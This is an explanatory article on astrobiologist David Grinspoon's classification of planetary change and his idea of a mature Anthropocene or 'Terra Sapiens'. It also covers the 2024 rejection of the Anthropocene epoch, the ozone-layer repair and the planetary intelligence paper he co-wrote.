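# David Grinspoon's proto-Anthropocene, mature Anthropocene and Terra Sapiens

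## Grinspoon and the Anthropocene debate

David Grinspoon is an American astrobiologist, a scientist who studies the conditions for life on Earth and elsewhere. He sorts planetary changes by their cause: random, biological, inadvertent or intentional. Humans now alter Earth mostly without meaning to, and Grinspoon calls this stage the proto-Anthropocene. He hopes that a mature Anthropocene will follow, in which people knowingly and wisely regulate their effect on the planet. He calls such a planet Terra Sapiens, or "Wise Earth".

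Grinspoon takes his vocabulary from the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the time in which human activity is a dominant force of change on Earth. Geologists spent some fifteen years considering whether to make it an official unit of Earth history before deciding against it in March 2024. Grinspoon had set out his main ideas by 2016, and he uses the word for a different purpose than the geologists do.

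### Career and writings

Grinspoon works in comparative planetology, which studies planets by comparing them. Holland (2018) writes in *Planetary Stewardship in the Anthropocene* that Grinspoon is particularly interested in how climates evolve on Earth-like planets and what this means for their habitability. The nearest such planet is Venus, whose oceans boiled away billions of years ago. He is on the science team of DAVINCI, a NASA mission to Venus planned for the early 2030s.

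For Grinspoon, studying other planets is a practical way to find out what people are doing to Earth. In the 1970s, spacecraft investigations of Venus helped scientists realise that chlorine destroys ozone, according to a Library of Congress post on his work. This led to the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and aerosols, were damaging Earth's ozone layer. A review of his book in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid gives another example, the modelling of Martian dust storms, which contributed to the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s.

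In 2012–13 Grinspoon was the first holder of the astrobiology chair that NASA and the Library of Congress set up together. At the library he researched and wrote *Earth in Human Hands*, using its collection of Carl Sagan's personal papers, and organised a public symposium on how long human civilisation might last. NASA made him its Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy in July 2023, according to Seed Daily's *PSI's David Grinspoon Appointed to New NASA Post* (2023). He has since left that job. SXSW London's speaker page, *David Grinspoon*, lists him as Senior Scientist at the Planetary Science Institute, where he worked before the NASA appointment. He is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University.

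Grinspoon's ideas predate his book *Earth in Human Hands*, which came out in December 2016. His 1989 doctoral thesis already suggested that a civilisation able to prevent catastrophic asteroid impacts marks a significant moment in its planet's evolution. He used "Terra Sapiens" in the title of his 2013 Carl Sagan Lecture to the American Geophysical Union, on the role of science in fostering a "wisely managed Earth". In 2014 he gave a TEDx talk in New York called "Terra Sapiens: Planetary Changes of the Fourth Kind", in which the fourth kind is intentional change. In the month of the book's publication, the online magazine Aeon ran an extract, which Grinspoon (2016) announced on his website in *Welcome to Terra Sapiens*. He also wrote shorter versions of the argument for NPR and the Washington Post. His 2022 paper with the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the physicist Sara Walker took up the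 related idea of planetary intelligence, meaning collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants acquire and apply at planetary scale.

Grinspoon had forerunners in the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who wrote of a "noosphere", a sphere of thought around the planet. Ny Tid's reviewer recognises this idea in Grinspoon's picture of satellites, computer models and human brains as a sort of nervous system for Earth. While the noosphere refers to the presence of mind on a planetary scale, Grinspoon is concerned with what that mind does, since people can know that they are altering a planet and still do so unwisely.

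### Epochs, eons and the search for a starting date

Geologists divide Earth's history into units that range from epochs, which are among the shorter ones and typically last millions of years, to eons, which last hundreds of millions or billions. There have been four eons: the Hadean, when debris from the formation of the planets was still crashing into Earth; the Archean, from about 4 billion years ago; the Proterozoic, from 2.5 billion; and the Phanerozoic, which began some 540 million years ago and continues today. The official current epoch, within the Phanerozoic, is the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago at the end of the last glaciation and has so far been much shorter than a typical epoch.

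The biologist Eugene Stoermer was using the word "Anthropocene" in the 1980s. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen came up with it independently at a scientific meeting in 2000, and the two then wrote a short essay arguing for it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *An Anthropocene Journey*. Crutzen knew that people had long been changing their surroundings. According to Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The meaning of the Anthropocene*, he meant that the Earth system as a whole had left the fairly stable conditions of the Holocene for a state that is still evolving.

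In *A Planet With Brains?* (2016), a commentary for NPR, Grinspoon lists three candidates for the start of the Anthropocene. The first is an "Early Anthropocene" many thousands of years ago, when people began to modify land and climate on a large scale. The second, which Crutzen at first favoured, is the industrial revolution, with its carbon dioxide emissions. The third is the layer of fallout from nuclear tests.

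Other researchers have suggested further dates, including one around 1610, when atmospheric carbon dioxide fell by about 10 parts per million. This may have happened because forest grew back over farmland in the Americas after the mass deaths that followed European colonisation. Zalasiewicz and colleagues reject this date because the fall was much smaller than the lasting rise of about 140 parts per million over the past two centuries.

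While he was writing the book, Grinspoon told an interviewer that he would choose the first atomic bomb tests to mark the start of the Anthropocene, partly because nothing else could have left the same signature and partly for their symbolism. After Hiroshima, he thought, people could no longer see themselves and their technology as they had before. This second reason concerns when people began to notice their own power, and has little to do with sediment. In the same interview, he said that the Anthropocene becomes interesting once the mass of humanity wakes up to its role.

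By 2016 Grinspoon had largely set aside the question of the date. He begins his Scientific American essay, *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?*, by remarking that experts argue most about when the Anthropocene began, whereas he would rather know when and how it will end, because the ending determines what sort of thing the Anthropocene is. If civilisation fails soon, the Anthropocene will have been a brief disturbance, something like the thin layer that marks the extinction of the dinosaurs. If people learn to look after the planet and keep doing so, it will have been the start of a change as deep as the origin of life. The starting date would be the same in both cases, so dating it more precisely would not distinguish them.

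His profession also has something to do with this. Astrobiologists who examine distant planets for signs of life cannot detect changes as small as those that mark an epoch, so they look for changes on the scale of an eon, such as an atmosphere that has filled with oxygen. In *Earth in Human Hands*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Grinspoon (2017) asked whether the word "epoch" understates what is happening now.

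Grinspoon told his interviewer that he expected one extreme or the other and did not think humanity would "muddle through". This is the weakest part of the argument, because a middle case is plausible, in which human influence lasts a very long time without anyone learning to manage it. Rockström, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *We are in the Anthropocene*, warn that the public underestimates how slowly the Earth system will recover, and that even small unavoidable emissions, such as those from food production, could keep global warming going.

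### The 2024 vote

Stratigraphers, the geologists who use layers of rock and sediment to divide up time, were responsible for deciding whether to formally recognize the Anthropocene. In 2009 their Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which covers roughly the last 2.6 million years, set up an Anthropocene Working Group. To define an epoch, the group had to find a reference layer, or "golden spike", in which anyone could identify the boundary. Twelve research teams proposed sites on five continents between 2020 and 2023.

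The working group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, where sediment settles in undisturbed seasonal layers that researchers can count year by year. Plutonium rises sharply between the summer and autumn layers of 1952, coinciding with the first atmospheric test of a hydrogen bomb, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The group also proposed a nominal time of day, 7:15 a.m. at the test site. The date falls near the start of the "Great Acceleration", the steep growth in emissions, mining, plastics and much else after the Second World War.

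The subcommission rejected the proposal on 4 March 2024. Four members voted in favour and twelve against, short of the 60 per cent needed for approval. IBB-CSIC (2024) gives two abstentions, which fits its figure of 18 voting members. Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026) gives three. On 20 March the International Union of Geological Sciences approved the result, and the Holocene remains the current epoch.

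Most opponents accepted that humans have transformed the planet, but objected to defining that transformation as an epoch with a single starting date. Farming, cities and the use of fire spread at different times in different places, and some of them go back many thousands of years. Some opponents would therefore call the Anthropocene a geological event. Events have no formal rank in the time scale, need no sharp boundary and can be very long. The standard comparison is the Great Oxygenation Event, in which bacteria oxygenated the early atmosphere. The ecologist Erle Ellis, who opposed recognizing an epoch and argues for an event instead, resigned from the working group because he found its concept of the Anthropocene too narrow, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene*.

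Zalasiewicz and colleagues, who represent the working group, reply that an event stretching back 50,000 years would include Mesolithic arrowheads, the pyramids and the Great Wall of China along with the hydrogen bomb. The word would then no longer identify the abrupt change of the mid-twentieth century, which is what Crutzen meant it to do. They also argue that the idea remains useful without official status, since Earth-system scientists, historians, artists and policymakers already rely on it. Both sides agree that the term is useful. In its statement confirming the rejection, IUGS (2024) calls it "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

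The dispute has not quite ended. Members of the working group complained at the time that the subcommission had allowed too little time for discussion and that many of its members had served beyond their permitted terms. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש*, reports that a paper published on 1 October 2026 calls for the release of unpublished documents and an independent review, while scientists involved in the decision maintain that they followed the rules. Jeong Jong-oh (2026), in *'인류세' 시작은 1952년…인간활동이 지구 대변화 주범이었다*, summarises a September 2026 paper that again proposes 1952 as a common reference point for all disciplines.

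### What the vote means for Grinspoon's scheme

This matters very little for the classification itself, because the four kinds of change differ in their causes, and identifying those causes does not depend on a layer of sediment in Ontario. An asteroid impact is random because blind physical forces cause it, and the burning of fossil fuels is inadvertent because the people who do it have other aims, as the summary in Globaia's *Homo sapiens* explains.

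Stratigraphers distinguish the causes of a geological change from the boundary that marks it. Zalasiewicz and colleagues point out that the Holocene officially begins near the end of a long thaw that had started around 8,000 years earlier, because geologists place boundaries where they can recognise and use them. A vote on whether or where to draw a boundary could not have shown whether Grinspoon's categories were right. Years before the decision, Grinspoon said that formal adoption did not interest him much and that the conversation about humanity's place in geological history would continue regardless.

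His wording is more open to criticism. The Aeon extract states flatly that "we have entered a new epoch of Earth history", which is not true in the official sense. Harford County Living's *Welcome to Terra Sapiens* (2017) reproduces the sentence. "Proto-Anthropocene" and "mature Anthropocene" also sound like subdivisions of a recognised unit, but readers have to take them as descriptions of human conduct.

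The vote creates a larger difficulty for Grinspoon's suggestion that Earth may be entering a fifth eon, the Sapiezoic. Critics of the proposed epoch objected that it was only 72 years old and that the future is not part of geological time. Eos' *Anthropocene Deserves Official Recognition, Some Experts Maintain* describes how some of the proposal's defenders tried to answer these objections. Both apply much more strongly to an eon, which by Grinspoon's own account would have to last hundreds of millions of years. No stratigraphic body could adopt the Sapiezoic now. It can only be a conjecture about the future, which is how Grinspoon presents it.

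The event proposal suits Grinspoon better in some ways, because its supporters, like him, compare human influence with the Great Oxygenation Event. People who prefer "event" to "epoch" can also support planetary management. Philip Gibbard, a Cambridge geologist, voted against the epoch. *The Anthropocene as Earth's natural to unnatural history transition* (Koster, Gibbard and Gibling, 2026), which he co-wrote, names a foundation for "urgent Earth System governance" as perhaps the biggest benefit of Anthropocene thinking. The Breakthrough Institute's essay starts from the event view and concludes that people must shape the Earth system deliberately. It justifies this by the interests of humans and the species they care about, whereas Grinspoon wants to improve the prospects of all life on Earth.

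But an event that covers every human impact since the Ice Age does not mark the division that matters most to Grinspoon. It groups people who could not have known what they were doing to the planet, such as the hunters who helped to wipe out the mammoths, with people who can know, such as those who burn coal today.

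## The four kinds of planetary change

In the abstract for a public lecture, Grinspoon called his classification "a taxonomy of planetary catastrophes". The four kinds differ in what causes the change and in what that cause can know. Grinspoon does not give a formal test, but one can sort his examples well by asking whether the cause can sense its effect on the planet and, if so, whether it then behaves differently.

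### Random change

Grinspoon's usual example of random change is the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. His Scientific American essay gives its diameter as 10 kilometres, and the impact left a crater some 200 kilometres wide on the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico. He also counts volcanic eruptions as random. Random here means that nothing alive on Earth helped cause the event. Such events still have physical causes, and a physicist could have calculated the asteroid's orbit.

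Other disasters are harder to classify. Harvard Magazine (2021) reports that the geologist Andrew Knoll considers the asteroid atypical, because the four other major extinctions of the past 500 million years resulted from interactions between living things and the rock, wind and water around them. The Siberian eruptions of 252 million years ago set off the largest of those four extinctions. Globaia lists the eruptions as random, but on Knoll's account they were only part of the cause. It therefore seems better to treat Grinspoon's kinds as causes that can combine in a single event than as exclusive categories.

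### Biological change

Grinspoon's main example of biological change is the Great Oxidation Event (or Great Oxygenation Event). It began with cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that evolved a new form of photosynthesis. They used sunlight to split water, built sugars with the hydrogen and released the oxygen as waste. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere around 2.4 or 2.5 billion years ago.

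The rise of oxygen was a disaster for most organisms then alive, because oxygen was poisonous to them. It also destroyed much of the methane in the air, a greenhouse gas that had kept the young Earth warm, and the planet froze over. Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017) reports that Grinspoon described this sequence in a Seattle lecture in January 2017. The freeze lasted until volcanoes had released enough carbon dioxide to warm the planet again. Geologists still argue about the timing, and the loss of methane is a leading but not established explanation for the glaciation.

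The same pollution eventually made animals possible, since they breathe oxygen. Some of the oxygen also formed the ozone layer, and Grinspoon points out in his NPR commentary that the layer's protection allowed life to leave the oceans and spread over the land.

A bacterium can sense the light and chemicals around it, but not what billions of its kind are doing to the atmosphere, and even if it could, it would be unable to decide to stop. Grinspoon joked in Seattle that the cyanobacteria presumably never discussed the matter. He uses their story to show that humans are not the first species to transform the planet and endanger others.

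### Inadvertent change

Humans change the planet inadvertently when they do something for a local reason and the effects add up across the world. Globaia gives the example of drivers on a highway. Each driver only wants to get somewhere, but the carbon dioxide from billions of such journeys alters the atmosphere. The journeys are deliberate, as is clearing a forest to make a field, but Grinspoon counts the change as inadvertent because nobody meant to cause the effect on the planet.

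Quanta Magazine (2025) dates people's use of fire to around a million years ago and calls it the start of the biggest disruption to life's use of energy since cyanobacteria appeared. For nearly all of that time, nobody had reason to suspect a global effect. In his interview with Holland, Grinspoon said that people developed their habits in a world that was "functionally infinite", where there was always more forest over the next mountain, so worrying about the planet would have seemed absurd.

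Grinspoon's examples imply, though he does not say so, that people differed little from cyanobacteria in their effect on the planet until they found out what they were doing. Unlike cyanobacteria, people were able to find out. In a passage from the book that appears in Goodreads' *Earth in Human Hands Quotes*, he rejects the comparison of humanity to a disease: "A cancer does not decide to change course." In his Long Now talk, he named awareness, intention and collaboration as things that humans have and cyanobacteria did not, and more tentatively added a sense of responsibility.

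### Intentional change and the ozone layer

A change is intentional when people understand their effect on the planet and act to change that effect. Grinspoon told Space.com that reforestation, the repair of the ozone layer and the Paris climate agreement are all examples. The Paris agreement is an awkward example because an emissions target is an intention and not yet a change in the atmosphere. The ozone layer is a better one because people damaged it inadvertently and then set out to repair it.

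Scientists discovered chlorine's effect on ozone while trying to explain why the atmosphere of Venus contains hardly any oxygen, even though sunlight there splits carbon dioxide, which should leave oxygen behind. Chlorine could explain the shortage because it also removes oxygen. When a chlorine atom meets an ozone molecule, it pulls away one of the three oxygen atoms. It then loses that atom to another loose oxygen atom and can react again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

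On Earth, the chlorine was coming from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. Solomon (2020), in *Risks to the stratospheric ozone shield in the Anthropocene*, highlights a review by Paul Crutzen from the same year that covered the threats from both CFCs and supersonic aircraft. Crutzen later argued for the Anthropocene.

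The argument that followed resembled the later one over global warming. Grinspoon said in his Seattle lecture that some people called the danger a hoax, while others tried to discredit the research or produced competing "science". In 1985 British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which countries have phased out CFCs, and industry developed substitutes.

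The shift from inadvertent to intentional change therefore took more than a decade. Before the 1970s, people who used CFCs did not know that they were damaging the ozone layer. From 1974 the danger was public knowledge, but most countries kept using CFCs. Governments did not act together on what scientists had told them until the treaty.

The ozone layer itself will take much longer to recover. Grinspoon's 2017 estimate of another fifty years or so was reasonable, but he was not quite right to attribute the delay to slow ozone-forming reactions. Ozone forms quickly, but the CFCs already in the atmosphere take decades to break down. In their 2022 assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, scientists projected that under existing policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over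 the Antarctic.

Other human influences could disturb this recovery. Mongabay (2023) describes research on Australia's huge forest fires of 2020, whose smoke rose high enough to trigger reactions that destroyed stratospheric ozone. If global warming, an inadvertent change, makes such fires more common, it will work against the intentional repair of the ozone layer.

Grinspoon calls the ozone case an "existence proof" that people can change course on a global scale. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) goes further and recommends the treaty as a model for restoring other parts of the Earth system. But one success is little evidence of how often others will follow. CFCs came from a fairly small industry that could switch to other products, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Grinspoon told his Seattle audience that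 global warming will in some ways be harder to fix.

### Emissions that people know about

Carbon dioxide today is in roughly the same position as CFCs were between 1974 and 1987. Governments acknowledged the danger of greenhouse gases in a 1992 United Nations convention, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. One can fairly ask whether a change is still inadvertent when the people causing it have known about it for more than thirty years.

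Whether carbon emissions are inadvertent depends on what the word means. Governments and energy companies know what carbon dioxide does, so their emissions are no longer inadvertent in the sense of being unnoticed. The warming is still unintended, though, because hardly anyone burns coal in order to warm the planet. Philosophers make a similar distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. Grinspoon's usage is closer to "unintended". According to a review of his book, he considers the changing climate inadvertent because it was a by-product of industrialisation and not its purpose.

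This reading keeps the classification consistent, but like the event proposal, it groups the mammoth hunters with people who burn coal today. One remedy would be to divide inadvertent change into unforeseen and foreseen. Grinspoon does not make this division, though something like it appears in his book. In the quotations on Goodreads, he names a lack of self-knowledge and an inability to act "with global intent" as two separate existential risks. The first leads to unforeseen damage, while the second leads people to cause damage they foresee.

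The difference also matters for blame. In *We're at the controls on planet Earth, but we're not in control* (2016), an extract from the book published by The Washington Post, Grinspoon writes that people are "not evil, just confused". That is a fair description of those who used CFCs in 1960, but it is too kind to anyone who understood the danger, could have reduced it and chose not to. Grinspoon is more critical on his website, Funky Science, where he says that denying humanity's partial control of Earth "is to avoid responsibility".

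Control is very unevenly spread, however. A commuter who understands global warming may still have to drive to work, and even a large country cannot stop the warming alone. This is part of what Grinspoon means by the Anthropocene dilemma, in which humans have global influence without global control. Knowing about an inadvertent change does not make it intentional until somebody can act on that knowledge.

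A country can also cause both kinds of change at once, for example by burning coal while phasing out CFCs. The labels therefore apply to particular effects, not to whole societies or periods. Change in Grinspoon's present-day proto-Anthropocene is mostly inadvertent, but some is already intentional. He said in Seattle that people have barely begun to make intentional changes.

### Cleverness, intention and wisdom

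A change can be good for the planet without anyone intending it. In The Planetary Society's *Astrobiologist David Grinspoon on life, the universe and everything* (2022), Grinspoon observes that China has a selfish reason to stop burning coal, because people can barely breathe in Beijing. He welcomes this because it means that progress does not depend on a perfectly benevolent world government. But if clean air were the only motive, any benefit to the climate would be a by-product, and therefore an inadvertent change by Grinspoon's own definitions. A planet that relied on such luck would not be Terra Sapiens, whose inhabitants must know what they are doing and intend it, although Grinspoon does not argue the point in this way.

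Terra Sapiens requires intention, but a comparable stage in another scheme does not. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) classifies planets by how they generate free energy, which is energy that can do work. Class I planets, such as Mercury, have no atmosphere, while Class II planets, such as Venus and Mars, have an atmosphere but no life. Class III planets have life that is too sparse to change them much, like Earth before the Great Oxidation Event, and Class IV planets have life that reshapes them, like Earth after it. On a Class V planet, a technological species would sustainably generate a large share of the free energy. For example, the paper estimates that solar panels covering the Sahara would produce about sixteen times as much energy as humanity now uses. It describes present-day Earth as a hybrid of Classes IV and V. People might reach Class V by planning,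 but the paper also allows that human and natural systems could organise themselves into that state, so a planet could in principle enter Class V without anyone intending it.

People can change a planet deliberately but badly, so intention is not enough either. Grinspoon told Space.com that he shares the "horror" many people feel at spraying material into the stratosphere to dim the sun, since nobody yet knows enough to do it safely. Such a project would be as intentional as the Montreal Protocol. He made a similar point about deliberate extinction. He does not object to the eradication of smallpox, but he thinks mosquitoes are a harder case because some birds eat them.

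Globaia's summary describes the step from inadvertent to intentional change as a step from cleverness to wisdom. It defines cleverness as the ability to solve problems through invention, and wisdom as the ability to act with an awareness of consequences. The definitions are useful, but Grinspoon's own examples show that the summary treats two separate steps as one, since people can stop changing the planet by accident and still be merely clever. In his interview with The Planetary Society, he says that people must take control over what kind of influence they have, then adds that doing so requires wisdom.

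CFCs were a clever and effective replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In the extract in The Washington Post, Grinspoon blames humanity's "restless cleverness" for much of its present trouble, but he also expects invention to help people out of it. In the Long Now talk, he called for a careful combination of innovation and restraint.

It is harder to say how anyone could recognise a wise change at the time. Grinspoon often judges by results. He told Holland that a species shows little wisdom if it threatens its own survival, but by that standard people may learn too late that they were foolish. In his book he gives more practical advice. "We should regard ourselves as apprentice planetary engineers," he writes, meaning that people should cut back on what is already doing harm, take the steps they know to be safe, and study the Earth system thoroughly before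 they try anything more drastic.

The Montreal Protocol fits that advice well. Governments removed a pollutant whose effects scientists understood, rather than adding a second substance to counteract it. They also kept correcting their work. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too.

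## From the proto-Anthropocene to the mature Anthropocene

In Grinspoon's proto-Anthropocene, people change the planet mostly inadvertently. In a mature Anthropocene they would still alter it on a large scale, but mostly on purpose, and wisely enough to keep going for a very long time. Centauri Dreams' *SETI in the Anthropocene* (2016), an essay on his book, describes the mature stage as a time when people use technology to repair past damage and begin a new period of planetary stability. According to The Space Review, Grinspoon thinks people will need to change the planet intentionally to limit the damage they have already caused inadvertently.

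Grinspoon does not always use the same name for the later stage. Seattle Astronomy reports that in his January 2017 lecture he spoke of a "true Anthropocene", which people should welcome although it is "yet only in its infancy". He almost certainly meant the mature Anthropocene, since he would hardly have welcomed the present damage. His wording implies that the mature stage has already begun while the proto-Anthropocene continues, so no single date will separate them.

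When Holland asked what a "good Anthropocene" would look like, Grinspoon named a different energy system, a population that levels off at a number the Earth can support, and technology that works with the planet's natural cycles. He said the changes in energy and population had begun, "but painfully slowly". He did not set a threshold for any of them, such as a level of emissions at which the Anthropocene would count as mature.

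Scientists, at least, already know that people are changing the planet. In the extract in The Washington Post, Grinspoon writes that this awareness could help people avoid doom "once propagated and integrated". In other words, enough people must know, and their knowledge must change what they do. The second requirement is most of what separates the proto-Anthropocene from the mature Anthropocene.

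### The Anthropocene dilemma

Grinspoon calls the present predicament the Anthropocene dilemma. In the book's words, people have achieved global impact but "have no mechanisms for global self-control". He compares humanity to an infant staring at its hands, aware of its powers but not yet in control of them. A Library of Congress (2025) post gives another of his images, in which someone who cannot drive wakes up at the wheel of a truck hurtling down a winding road, with everything they love inside. The driver cannot get out, and letting go of the wheel would be worse than learning to steer, which is why Grinspoon does not simply tell people to stop interfering with the planet. With its single driver, the image leaves out a large part of the problem, which is that billions of people disagree about where to go.

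In *A Planet With Brains?*, Grinspoon restates the dilemma in terms of feedback, which occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. Positive feedback strengthens the original change, good or bad. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Negative feedback opposes the change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. Grinspoon argues that a planet is unstable when a species gains global influence before global control, because positive feedbacks then threaten catastrophe. Conscious awareness can supply stabilising negative feedback, which, he writes, "merely requires recognizing a problem and acting to fix it".

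The commentary does not specify which positive feedbacks Grinspoon has in mind. A lack of control leaves existing feedbacks unrestrained but does not create new ones. Existing ones include melting ice and an economy in which cheap energy supports more people and machines, which then use more energy. Negative feedback can also arise without awareness. If global warming killed enough people or ruined enough industry, emissions would fall without anyone deciding to cut them. The advantage of awareness is that people can respond to a forecast before the harm itself forces them to stop.

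### How the feedback can fail

For awareness to work like a thermostat, people have to detect a change, understand its cause, agree on a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They did this for the ozone layer, but the process is incomplete for carbon dioxide and can fail at any step.

Detection is the strongest part. NASA's CERES satellite instruments measure Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025) reports that the imbalance's growth is accelerating. Such measurements depend on continued government funding, and people monitor many other changes far less closely. Grinspoon told Holland that dangerous industrial chemicals are poisoning the biosphere, with partly unknown consequences.

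The satellite record also shows why changes to the planet are harder to understand than to detect. Earth is absorbing more energy partly because ice and cloud cover are shrinking, and partly because the air contains fewer polluting particles, which reflect sunlight. A government that cleans the smoke from its power stations saves lives, but it also removes some of the haze that had been offsetting part of the warming, an effect it would miss if it monitored only the air over its cities.

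People then have to agree. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, point to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. No neutral formula therefore turns what each country wants into what humanity wants, so governments have to bargain, which takes time. They can still reach agreement, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

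Governments have agreed on climate goals more than once, but emissions have kept rising. Some people lack the means to act. Grinspoon mentions households in rural China and other poor countries that still cook over wood or peat because they have no other source of energy. Others could act but profit from delay. Grinspoon also encourages individuals to make small changes, such as eating a little less red meat each week, because these add up. They add up only if a great many people make them, since one person's restraint has no noticeable effect.

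Checking the result is also slow, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries and the oceans take a long time to warm or cool. If every country cut its emissions sharply today, governments would still wait many years to see a clear effect on temperature. A thermostat with such a long delay would let the room get far too hot before it switched off the heating. People therefore have to notice and respond faster than the damage builds up.

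### Planetary intelligence

The 2022 paper by Frank, Grinspoon and Walker presents the argument more formally. Under its definition, collective knowledge counts as planetary intelligence only if it is also part of how the planet's connected systems work. Those systems include the air, the oceans, the rocks and the biosphere, meaning all life on the planet. On Earth they now also include the technosphere, the planet-wide system of human technology and the flows of energy and matter it drives. The geologist Peter Haff, who proposed the term "technosphere", included bureaucracies in it.

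The paper describes four stages through which an inhabited planet might pass.

| Stage | Example | Effect on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth in the Archean eon | Life exists, but its feedbacks on the planet are weak |
| Mature biosphere | Earth after the Great Oxidation Event | Life strongly affects the air, oceans and rocks, and may help to stabilise them |
| Immature technosphere | Earth today | Technology drives the planet into new states that nobody chose |
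| Mature technosphere | None known | People deliberately adjust their technology to keep civilisation and the biosphere stable |

The immature technosphere corresponds to the proto-Anthropocene and the mature technosphere to the mature Anthropocene. Frank and colleagues call the present the "early-Anthropocene". This is confusing because Grinspoon's NPR commentary uses "Early Anthropocene" for a possible starting date many thousands of years ago.

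They also propose five properties a planet would need to count as intelligent. The first is emergence, which means the whole behaves in ways its separate parts do not. The second is a set of networks that carry information around the planet. Third, some of that information must be semantic, meaning that it matters to whatever receives it. Oxygen levels in the air can rise and fall on a lifeless planet too, but only living things respond to the change as a signal. Fourth, the planet must be a complex adaptive system, in which many partly independent agents produce a joint pattern that then influences each of them. Fifth, it must show autopoiesis, or self-making, as a living cell does when it keeps rebuilding the parts it needs to stay alive.

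Frank and colleagues find most of these properties in today's civilisation, but not autopoiesis, because industry is damaging the stable climate it depends on. They therefore rank the immature technosphere below the mature biosphere that came before it. On their account, Earth has recently become less intelligent as a planet, even though it now has a technological civilisation.

That ranking makes sense only because their "intelligence" does not require awareness. They cite evidence that bacteria sense their surroundings, communicate and even learn, and they suggest that networks of such organisms may have regulated the planet long before there were brains. This idea draws on James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep Earth habitable. Critics have objected that natural selection could not produce such regulation, and the paper acknowledges that the question is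 still open. Of the four stages, only a mature technosphere would require Grinspoon's intentional change.

### What the paper measures

The paper comes closest to a measurement with a ratio from a 2021 study by Savitch, Frank and others. It compares how fast a population grows with how fast it changes its climate:

γ = t_growth / t_climate = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

S is the sensitivity of the climate to carbon dioxide, P is each person's yearly emissions, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can tolerate. The growth time is 1/B, and the climate time is the number of years a population of N would take to warm the planet by ΔT.

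Suppose a civilisation's birth rate is 2 per cent a year, so its growth time is 50 years, and its full-sized population warms the planet by 0.03°C a year. If the planet can tolerate 3°C of warming, the climate time is 100 years and γ is 0.5. If the planet can tolerate only 1°C, the climate time falls to about 33 years and γ rises to 1.5. In the model, a civilisation with γ above 1 pushes its planet past the tolerable limit within a few generations, and its population collapses. Frank and colleagues associate values above 1 with the early Anthropocene and values below 1 with a mature one.

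One run of the model starts from Earth's conditions in 1850. In that run, the Anthropocene begins only around 2800, and the population then halves within three centuries. Real warming is already well under way, so the run illustrates how a collapse could happen but does not predict when.

The formula contains no term for knowledge or intention. Before the industrial revolution, γ was far below 1 because people emitted so little, but nobody was managing the planet. So a low γ may be necessary for a mature Anthropocene, but it isn't proof that a civilisation has reached one.

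The five properties are not based on measurements. The paper charts how strongly each property appears at each stage, but its authors describe the chart as schematic. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that the authors regard the paper as a "thought experiment", and Frank called it "speculative" in an interview with WPR.

It is also unclear what would count as success. Grinspoon treats the repair of the ozone layer as proof that people can change course, but the paper calls it only a "nascent" example of planetary intelligence, because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally. A mature technosphere would need more than the sum of such decisions, though it would not need a world government. A benevolent dictator would arguably not qualify, since one person's control is local too. The paper suggests that democracies and other forms of government could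 produce global order without a single authority, but it does not explain how to distinguish that order from many treaties that work well.

### Later uses of the idea

Writers have since extended these ideas more than they have tested them. Globaia's *Planetary Sapience*, a page last updated in July 2026, builds on the 2022 paper to propose a programme of planetary stewardship. The programme would combine scientific knowledge, the knowledge of many communities and artificial intelligence to monitor and protect the planet, and the page counts the United Nations treaty on the high seas as a step in that direction. It describes the immature technosphere as a civilisation unaware of its effects. That was a fair description of the 1950s, but many people are now aware of the effects and their awareness has led to too little change.

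Globaia also summarises two later works on mature technospheres. Likavčan (2024) argues that successful technospheres "fold back into" their biospheres, which Globaia takes to mean that mature technology would be indistinguishable from natural processes. Likavčan and Frank (2025) treat economies as a form of planetary metabolism that uses energy and materials under the same physical limits as living things.

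Grinspoon tends to imagine people in a mature Anthropocene as skilled and visible managers of their planet. But a technosphere that had folded back into its biosphere might be barely visible. Frank and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2022, that long-lived civilisations might disturb their planets less than early searchers for extraterrestrial life expected.

### A story of growing up

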